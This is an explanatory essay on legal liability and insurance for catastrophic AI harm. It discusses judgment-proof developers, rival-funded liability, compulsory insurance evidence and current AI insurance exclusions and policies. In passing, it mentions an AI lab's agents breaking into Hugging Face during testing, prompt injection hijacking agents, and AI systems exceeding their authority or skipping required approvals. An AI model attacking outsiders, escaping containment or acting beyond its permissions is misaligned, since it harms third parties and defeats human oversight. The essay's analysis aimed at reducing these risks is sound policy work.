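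He thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Their spending has since grown, and their planned capital spending for 2026 averages about $180 billion each (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). A $20 billion judgment would hurt any of them, but it would equal about a ninth of that average.

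OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Trout thought both might have to raise money from investors to pay $20 billion, and that OpenAI could quickly go bankrupt if its investors tried to pull out instead.

Their revenue has grown enormously since then. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). At those rates, either company takes in $20 billion in between three and four months. But these figures extrapolate recent revenue to a full year and leave out costs. Trout cites earlier projections that implied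 OpenAI could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Whether either company could pay $20 billion without new investment depends on its cash and debts, which revenue figures don't include.

In mid-2025, smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had revenue of about $30 million and $100 million a year, respectively. Even with fast growth since then, a $20 billion judgment would probably bankrupt them. Trout considers xAI financially safer than most start-ups because it controlled a huge data centre and had the backing of its founder, Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion. But limited liability would normally also stop victims from collecting from Musk just because he owned the company, so his wealth would help them only if he chose to put in more money.

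### Why a high share price isn't cash

By late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That valuation is about 70 times the damages, but it doesn't guarantee that the company could pay them.

OpenAI's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and it mostly reflects profits that investors expect years from now. The company can turn some of that value into cash by selling new shares, but after a disaster it would need the money just when its shares were hardest to sell. If investors still thought its future profits were worth $200 billion, they might put in $20 billion to keep it in business. If they expected a ban, more lawsuits and customers to leave, they might put in nothing.

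Bankruptcy might not raise much money for victims either. Trout notes that the start-ups' assets are mainly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. Californian law doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor, so staff could take much of that knowledge elsewhere within weeks. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as chips, would usually collect before accident victims did.

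OpenAI's high valuation may still deter carelessness, even if victims can't be paid from it. The owners of a $1.4 trillion company would lose far more than $20 billion if a disaster destroyed it. Shavell's model counts only the assets a court could seize, and Trout criticises it for ignoring future profits and everything else owners and managers lose in a bankruptcy.

A developer can also lose its value by falling behind its competitors. Suppose a start-up is worth $40 billion. Waiting three months to finish its safety tests would cut the chance of a ruinous disaster from 2% to 1%, but would raise by five percentage points the chance that a competitor takes its market. On average, waiting would save the owners $400 million (1% of $40 billion) and cost them $2 billion (5% of $40 billion), so they release the model without waiting. Even if they could be made to pay $100 billion for the disaster,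 waiting would save them only $1 billion on average, which is still less than the $2 billion it would cost them.

For reasons like these, Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the industry's incentives. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both previously treated it as the main one. He asks readers to imagine that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that either would behave very differently.

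That is an appeal to intuition, and it depends on the $20 billion figure. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Paying for a disaster of that size would take nearly two years of OpenAI's revenue at the reported rate, even if the company had no other expenses. So the largest developers can probably pay for a serious cyberattack, but most of the industry could not pay the damages from the most harmful disasters.

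### Deployers with little money

Many of the companies that deploy AI models have far less money than the companies that train them. A ten-person firm could run an agent that disrupts a payment network and causes $100 million in losses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the strict liability bill described earlier, gives as one reason for holding developers liable that no single deployer could absorb or insure a catastrophic loss.

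For smaller disasters, how much victims recover can depend on how a state divides damages between defendants. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a rule under which a defendant must pay the whole award if it bears at least 51% of the fault and the other defendants have no money. Below that threshold, it pays only its own share. The paper's examples involve a rich deployer and a penniless user, but the rule would work the same way between a rich developer and a penniless deployer. If the developer were 60% to blame for the payment network's $100 million in losses, it would owe the full amount. If it were 30% to blame, it would owe $30 million and the victims would bear the remaining $70 million.

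Such a rule gives a developer a strong reason to keep its share of the blame below 51%. It could do this by making its model safer, or by leaving more of the safety decisions to customers, who would then bear more of the blame and might have no money to pay for the harm.

### Requiring companies to have enough at stake

A government could ban companies that don't have enough money to pay. The developer in the running example would need about $16.7 billion before it chose high care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such rules can shut out companies whose work is worthwhile. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude companies that could easily afford the expected damage. In AI, a minimum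 of $16.7 billion would leave frontier development to a few very large companies, including some that take less care than the excluded start-ups.

Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by replacing a rare, enormous bill with a regular premium that a smaller company can afford, provided an insurer will sell the policy. Shavell also discusses direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, since managers with no money at stake may still fear prison. In a model by Chen and co-authors, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can discourage them from giving their products too much autonomy. But when companies can direct research specifically at preventing a large-scale disaster, no liability rule in the model produces the best result, and regulation can do better.

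### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover claims on a failed competitor. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it is, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI products.

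Suppose the developer with $2 billion takes no care and causes the $20 billion disaster. It loses its $2 billion, and four rivals with equal shares pay $4.5 billion each, so victims now recover everything. The developer still can't lose more than $2 billion, so its own incentives haven't changed, and any improvement in safety has to come from the rivals.

They have a good reason to seek one. While the developer takes no care, the four rivals together face expected payments of $360 million a year. High care would reduce this to $72 million. The developer would need at least $118 million a year to choose high care, so the rivals could pay it that much and still be $170 million a year better off. That $170 million equals society's gain when the developer moves from no care to high care.

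Companies needn't pay in cash. Friedman expects them to share tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in models. A developer normally has little reason to give such tools to its competitors, but it would have one if a competitor's disaster could cost it $4.5 billion. Companies might also agree to outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer that they own together and that charges careful members less. Many of the largest American law firms already share insurers of this kind, Friedman notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Rival developers also know in detail how these systems are built and where companies cut corners, which most regulators don't.

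The law firms, however, can choose whom to insure. Under Friedman's plan, a developer would be responsible for every other company in the scheme, including one that refused an audit. A start-up with $2 billion would have little to fear from its rivals' disapproval. The other members would need some way to apply pressure, such as a rule allowing the mutual to report an uncooperative member to a regulator that could stop its training runs.

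### Free-riding and collusion

Each rival would also prefer that the others pay for the start-up's care. High care would save each of the four rivals $72 million a year, but it would cost $118 million, so none of them would pay for it alone. One might pay the $30 million needed for standard care, since that would save it $45 million, but it would still do better if another rival paid. With nine rivals instead of four, even standard care would save each of them only $20 million, so none would pay for it alone.

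The solution is for the rivals to act together, but competition law makes that risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, identifies three concerns: agreements to limit output, agreements to divide up the market, and the exchange of information. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the test that American courts usually apply, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would write an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt.

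The exemption would be easy to draft for sharing a tool that detects dangerous behaviour, but much harder for the agreements that matter most in a race. If five developers agree not to release new models until they pass certain tests, they may prevent a disaster, but they also restrict output, and each can charge more for its old model while it waits. They could also set tests that a newcomer can't afford. They might even have a respectable motive, since every newcomer without much money adds to the bill they could face. A legislature could exempt only agreements that an agency has reviewed, but the agency would then need some of the expertise that Friedman wants to draw from the companies.

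### Unfairness to careful companies

A careful developer would have to pay for a disaster that it did nothing to cause and may have tried to prevent. Friedman answers that safer companies would owe less. But computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a company is. If the formula used computing power alone, a careful developer with 40% of the industry's computing power would owe eight times as much as a reckless one with 5% when a third developer failed. The careful developer could cut its bill only by shrinking, because better safeguards wouldn't reduce its share.

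Size is relevant because larger models can usually do more damage. But a formula that rewarded care would also have to include a more direct measure of it, such as audit results or a record of past incidents. Somebody would have to collect that information and defend it against companies that disliked their scores.

The scheme could also weaken the incentives of companies rich enough to pay their own damages. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a developer close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy what was left of it. He therefore considers having rivals pay earlier, once damages pass a fixed amount.

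Setting that amount too low would be dangerous. If a developer that could afford the whole $20 billion had to pay only the first $4 billion, its expected yearly cost would be $80 million with no care, $90 million with standard care and $166 million with high care, so it would switch from high care to none. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay. This would restore much of the developer's incentive to take care if it survived long enough to repay the loan.

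The scheme also requires a court to find the first company liable, so it doesn't help victims who can't prove their case. And the rivals may not have the money when victims need it. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one frontier developer would probably scare customers and investors away from the others, which would then have to find billions of dollars while their share prices were falling.

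## Does compulsory insurance make companies safer?

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risks every year, before anything goes wrong. This can change the behaviour of a company too poor to pay for a disaster. In the last section, the developer with $2 billion took no care, because a $20 billion disaster would cost it only the $2 billion. Suppose the law now requires it to carry $20 billion of cover, and an insurer is willing to sell it. The table gives the developer's yearly cost under two kinds of premium, ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit.

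| Level of care | Spending on care | Premium that matches the developer's care | Total cost | Total cost if the premium is $400 million regardless of care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Standard | $50 million | $200 million | $250 million | $450 million |
| High | $150 million | $80 million | $230 million | $550 million |

If the premium reflects how careful the developer is, the developer chooses high care, at a cost of $230 million a year, as a company with $20 billion of its own would. It also drops any project that earns less than that, whereas without insurance it would go ahead with any project that earned more than $40 million a year.

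If the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, it has to charge $400 million to break even on average, and the developer then takes no care. This moral hazard can leave the public in more danger than no insurance would. An uninsured developer with $10 billion takes standard care because its own money is at stake. With full cover at a flat price, it takes none, and the expected harm doubles from $200 million to $400 million a year.

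Insurers often respond with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. With a flat premium, the developer would choose standard care only if the deductible were at least $5 billion, and high care only if it were at least about $16.7 billion. A developer with $2 billion can't pay either amount. According to Trout, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, not as a way for insurers to control moral hazard. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a large effect on behaviour, but the experiment he cites was about health insurance.

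### How insurers reduce risk

To make its customers safer, an insurer has to find out how careful they are and make their cover depend on it. It can start by inspecting a company before selling it a policy, as insurers have long done with boilers. At a frontier developer, inspectors might check how it protects its model weights, whether agents can reach the internet during tests, and what its tests for dangerous capabilities found.

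The insurer can also refuse to sell cover unless the customer takes precautions. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which makes staff prove their identity with something besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could demand protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it. An insurer needs to know less to set a condition than to price every level of care. For example, an insurer that could recognise high care could charge companies that take it $80 million and refuse to cover companies that take less.

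But the inspectors may not be able to tell high care from standard care. The insurer would then charge $200 million for both, so high care would cost the developer $350 million in total and standard care $250 million. The developer would stop at standard care, because an insurer can lower premiums only for precautions it can verify.

An exclusion is a type of loss that the policy doesn't cover. If a policy excluded attacks by agents whose safeguards the developer had switched off, a rich developer would have a strong reason to keep the safeguards on. A developer with $2 billion would have much less to lose, and its victims would have no insurer to pay them. A law that lets insurers exclude the worst disasters therefore leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved for those disasters.

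An insurer can keep monitoring a developer after selling it a policy. Weil expects AI policies to last a year and cover everything a developer does, with a new assessment if the developer starts a new frontier training run or decides to publish a model's weights. He expects insurers to charge more when they have little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its models.

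Insurers sometimes pay for research too. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they tested how well cars protect people in crashes long before the federal regulator did. They also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. An insurer can benefit from reducing danger, even though danger brings in its customers. Once it has sold a policy at a fixed premium, every accident it prevents saves it money, and safer customers can afford more cover.

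### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence that premiums can make companies safer comes from American petrol stations. In 1988, the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds. State funds typically charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and raised most of their money from fuel taxes.

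By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks before and after the change.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
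| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference of nearly a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

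The premiums help explain why. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At the time of purchase, the discount for choosing a double-walled tank had a present value of over $5,300 over 30 years, while the tank cost only about $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Owners covered by a state fund got no discount.

Michigan started with more leaks and slightly older tanks than Illinois, so it had more room to improve. That could explain some of the difference, although Michigan's leaks also fell by a larger percentage. Mass closures don't explain the difference, because the share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in both states. Among sites that stayed open, leaks fell by 34% in Michigan and 22% in Illinois.

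Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid leaks to avoid higher premiums. A leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, but an owner who failed to report one risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of cover. Buyers also usually test the soil before they purchase a site, so owners couldn't expect to hide a leak forever.

The state funds also enforced rules poorly. They could refuse to pay owners who broke federal standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that owners and state legislators tended to treat payment as an entitlement, and that withholding it would also have delayed the cleanup. A private insurer, by contrast, risks its own money. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance for fuel tanks can work even where small firms escape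 fines through bankruptcy and ignore safety rules.

The Michigan study compares priced insurance with a flat-fee fund, which correspond to the two kinds of premium in the table at the start of this section. It doesn't compare insured owners with uninsured ones. Insurers could also judge the risk easily, because a tank's age and material are simple to check and everyone knew that bare steel rusts. No known feature predicts an AI disaster nearly as well.

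### Oil drillers and motorists

A study of oil drilling in Texas comes closer to comparing insured and uninsured companies. A 2001 law required drillers to post bonds or otherwise insure against damage that their own assets couldn't cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental outcomes. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), reports that small drillers broke fewer water protection rules in the two years after the law passed than in the two years before, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. This is the pattern we would expect if small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to limit what they could lose.

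Part of the improvement came from many small drilling firms cutting production and those with the worst records leaving the market. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Boomhower adds that some expensive production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect on AI start-ups, but it is less clear that this would make anyone safer. In Texas, the large firms were the careful ones, but in AI the largest developers build the most capable models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

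The evidence on car insurance is less encouraging. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) as strong evidence that drivers took less care once they had insurance. An insurer with millions of customers can't watch how each of them drives, but the results look better when drivers are monitored. Trout describes a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring began.

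In the studies Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution had little benefit and sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance for large spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. He attributes the difference to insurers working harder when a single claim could cost them a lot.

### Why cyber insurance has done little for security

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for many AI risks, and Schwarcz and Wolff think it has largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, but they started with little data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but most victims of ransomware or espionage didn't have to report the attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled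 or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggle to judge how secure a company is. Most send out long questionnaires, which can show that a company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. A more thorough inspection might annoy customers, and brokers can move those customers to a less demanding insurer. Premiums therefore depend mostly on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security may not get a lower premium, as in the flat-premium column of the table.

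Insurers can still demand particular safeguards, and many do. But they often have little evidence about which ones work, partly because lawyers encourage secrecy after a breach.

This evidence shows how insurers operate, but not how many attacks insured companies would have suffered without their policies. Trout also points out that cyber insurers have estimated their total losses fairly well. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year. He attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to changes in attackers' tactics.

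Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can make money without making anyone safer. If it knows that 2% of its customers will suffer a major attack each year, it can charge them all enough to cover the claims. But it can reward careful customers only if it knows which ones they are.

### Do insurers have the incentive to regulate?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as private regulators. Trout quotes them as saying that insurers, like regulators, must assess the likely harm and decide which safety measures are worthwhile. Insurers then investigate claims and work out who caused the damage, as a court does.

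Abraham and Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often don't try to make their customers safer. One reason is that competitors can benefit from the work without paying for it. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour in AI agents would cost an insurer $30 million and prevent $50 million in claims across the industry. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $10 million, so it wouldn't pay for the test, but an insurer with the whole market would. Another reason is that a customer that has become much safer may stop buying insurance if the law doesn't require it.

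Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid lawsuits. Trout cites research that found insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how not to be sued, and did less to promote fair workplaces. Other research found that insurers of company directors often failed to take measures that could have limited misconduct.

Both sides accept that insurers sometimes make companies safer, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether AI is a promising case. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage the risks of self-driving cars reasonably well, because crashes are visible and frequent. They are much more doubtful about chatbots and agents, whose failures companies can often keep secret, and about catastrophes, where insurers have few past cases to study.

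### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Trout sets out the conditions under which he expects insurance to reduce harm. The table compares the main ones with the state of frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- |
| Companies would otherwise take too little care, especially over rare disasters that hurt outsiders | Trout thinks so, because developers are racing one another and tend to be overconfident |
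| The insurer has a few large customers with large policies | There are few frontier developers, but they would buy such large policies only if the law required it |
| The insurer can model the risk, or at least knows that it exists | Poor, because models change quickly and insurers have few past losses to study |
| Victims can soon trace the harm to the company | Good when a developer's own agents attack someone, poor when criminals misuse a model |
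| Liability is clear, and preferably strict | Not in the United States, where courts have yet to settle basic questions |
| The insurer specialises in the industry and covers most of it | No such insurer exists for frontier AI |

Several of these conditions depend on how a legislature writes the requirement. Trout warns against making many developers and deployers buy about $100 million of cover each for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, wait to see what claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would meet the requirement through captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and have little reason to demand more care than the parent wants to take.

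Trout would instead make only the leading developers buy cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more, for a list of catastrophes that insurers couldn't exclude. The law would ban captives and require insurers to have a high financial rating. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies, so the government would encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, or else force the insurance industry to form one. That insurer would cover almost the whole market and could profit from research that benefited every developer.

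The lack of data is harder to fix by law. Trout's survey of past disasters suggests that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely. Life insurers planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19. Insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. People have already anticipated many possible AI catastrophes, but an insurer can't work out from that whether the yearly risk is 0.4% or 2%.

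A premium based only on the size of a developer's operations wouldn't reward careful testing, but it would discourage developers from expanding risky projects that earn too little. In the example, the flat $400 million premium prevents any project that earns less than that, including some good ones. A project that earns $300 million, for instance, would be worthwhile with high care.

A premium can also correct for a developer's overconfidence. In the first section, a developer chose standard care because it underestimated the benefit of high care. If its insurer knew the true figures and offered to cut the premium from $200 million to $80 million in return for high care, the developer would choose high care whatever it believed about the risk. Trout expects established insurers to judge rare disasters better than start-up founders do, since an insurer that habitually underestimates risk goes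 out of business.

Premiums are less likely to slow a race between developers. The $40 billion start-up in the last section could halve its risk of disaster from 2% to 1% by waiting three months, but waiting would cost it $2 billion on average in lost market share. If it had $20 billion of cover, waiting would reduce its expected claims, and so its fair premium, by only $200 million. An insurer could do more by refusing to cover any developer that hadn't finished its tests. If it also insured the start-up's rivals on the same condition, the start-up would lose much less market share by waiting.

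### Why insurance needs liability

Liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. A developer that expects never to be liable has no reason to buy it, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report that praised insurance. Forcing the developer to buy a policy doesn't solve the problem, because the premium reflects the claims the insurer expects to pay, not the harm people suffer.

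In the first section's example, a developer that expected to pay for a disaster only half the time chose standard care instead of high care. Compulsory insurance wouldn't change that choice, because the fair premiums would halve too. If a legislature shielded the developer from all liability, the premium would fall to little more than the insurer's administrative costs, and the developer would take no care. Weil and Arnold give several reasons why liability might fall short, including gaps in existing law, legal shields for companies that follow certain practices, and weak enforcement.

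A legislature could avoid this by requiring policies that pay victims whether or not a court would hold the developer liable. Premiums would then reflect the harm itself. But someone would still have to decide whether the developer's model caused the harm, so the arrangement would closely resemble strict liability with compulsory insurance.

Trout warns that a negligence rule could also discourage some safety research if one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge a company's care against what its competitors do, so the insurer would want every developer to meet the usual standard, which would defeat most claims. But it might not want to pay for research that raised the standard, because customers that fell behind would then be liable. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for harm whether or not the developer was careful, so it gains from anything that prevents harm.

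Insurers could also lobby for laws that reduce their customers' liability. Trout is somewhat reassured by a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence.

### Insurers instead of certifiers

Weil wants insurers to do the job that other proposals would give to private certifiers that developers choose and pay. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer could hire the same experts as a certifier, or pay an independent firm to run the tests.

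Weil finds support in the history of Underwriters Laboratories, the product tester that supporters of certification cite. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. He argues that it earned its authority while it answered to the insurers who paid for its mistakes.

Weil also claims that the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. This seems too optimistic, given Trout's warnings about exclusions. If the government wants insurers to cover particular catastrophes, it has to decide which ones and estimate how much damage they might do.

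Developers could also shop for a lenient insurer, just as they might for a lenient certifier. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. This is convincing for car crashes, but less so for rare disasters. Suppose a developer takes standard care, but an insurer mistakes this for high care and charges $80 million a year instead of $200 million. The insurer loses $120 million a year on average. Yet if the yearly risk is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens for ten years. During that time, the insurer looks profitable and takes customers from more cautious competitors, and the managers who set the price may retire before a disaster happens.

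Solvency rules reduce this danger by making insurers hold money against large losses, which certifiers don't have to do. But an insurer can be judgment-proof too, for example if it has promised to pay $20 billion and has only $5 billion. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor once losses exceed what it could pay. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

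He also expects ordinary insurance to provide some protection against those risks, because the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Better containment during tests might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and might one day stop something much worse. But other precautions matter almost entirely for catastrophes. Checking whether a model can help someone design a pandemic virus would prevent very few ordinary claims, so an insurer that couldn't pay for a pandemic would have little financial reason to require such checks.

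## How much AI risk will insurers cover now?

The largest specialist AI policies on sale in late 2026 pay up to about $50 million, one four-hundredth of the $20 billion of cover the developer bought in the last section's example. Dozens of insurance groups have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, although few seem to have done so yet.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

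Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Older policies don't mention generative AI, so they may cover the harm it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times.

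Other ordinary policies can cover AI harms too. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) suggests that employment insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, for example. But a business with silent cover may not know whether it is insured until a court decides. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

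The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Three of its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026.

| Form | What it removes | Example of a claim it could remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer gets hurt following a shop chatbot's instructions, or the chatbot defames a rival |
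| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot defames a rival (the policy would still cover the injured customer) |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | A balcony designed with generative AI collapses after the builder has finished |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses," according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition probably includes most AI agents, since they run on language models, but Verisk is considering separate exclusions for agents.

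Using AI for a small part of a job can be enough to lose cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the broadest exclusion form could exclude the claim. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote even wider wording, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a victim's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

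### Filing an exclusion is not the same as using it

Insurers generally have to file new standard policy wording with state regulators before using it. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched those filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

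A record in force means that an insurer may use the wording in that state, whether or not any policy contains it. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, mistakes records for policies. The 2,369 records also cover several kinds of insurance, including umbrella and professional policies, though Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes them all as exclusions from general liability. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed, so a typical group may account for dozens of records. Each group could attach the wording to thousands of policies or to none.

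So far, insurers seem to have used ISO's AI exclusions sparingly. AIG says it adopts ISO's forms automatically but, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral, it told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, which can also apply to AI claims.

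Competition may limit how widely insurers exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they do. But regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to use AI exclusions, according to a report that CSIS cites. Because business policies usually renew every year, many insurers could start using the exclusions within months of a bad year of claims.

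### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and Cowbell's goes on sale in January 2027. The table draws mainly on CSIS, but Munich Re's limit comes from Hindustan Times and the terms of Cowbell's policy come from the National Law Review.

| Seller | What triggers payment, or the main condition | Reported limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | An AI tool misses an agreed target for accuracy or errors | $50 million |
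| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | The customer must first obtain certification under a safety standard for AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla AI, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London | An AI system underperforms, produces false information or breaks regulations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Someone sues a medium-sized or large business over its use of generative AI | — |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights or a breach of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models | — |
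| Cowbell | A small or medium-sized business's AI exceeds its authority, skips a required approval, exposes data or gives unsafe answers | — |

Munich Re's payout trigger avoids much of the argument about fault. Suppose a lender uses a model to screen mortgage applications, and the insurer agrees to pay if more than 2% of its decisions are wrong. The insurer can test the model on thousands of past applications before setting a price. If the error rate later reaches 3%, the lender can claim without proving that anyone was careless. Munich Re does insure a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The approach works because the tool does one job many times. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which does thousands of different jobs and whose most dangerous failure may never come up in a test.

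Insurers often run simulations to estimate how frequently a model will make mistakes. AIUC, Trout's employer, also requires outside evaluators to check customers against its standard every three months. Its standard is the closest thing on the market to the inspections that supporters of AI insurance hope for.

These policies can still have large gaps. Some cover only the models a customer has listed, and only for the purpose the customer declared, according to Bloomberg Law. A business that switches to a newer model may lose its cover. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to every frontier model, since even developers can't fully explain their models' behavior.

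### The largest developers

Specialist AI insurers told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have a commercial reason to give large estimates, but a $50 million limit is small even compared with bills that developers have already faced. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times that limit, to settle a copyright case, and that its insurance didn't cover the full amount.

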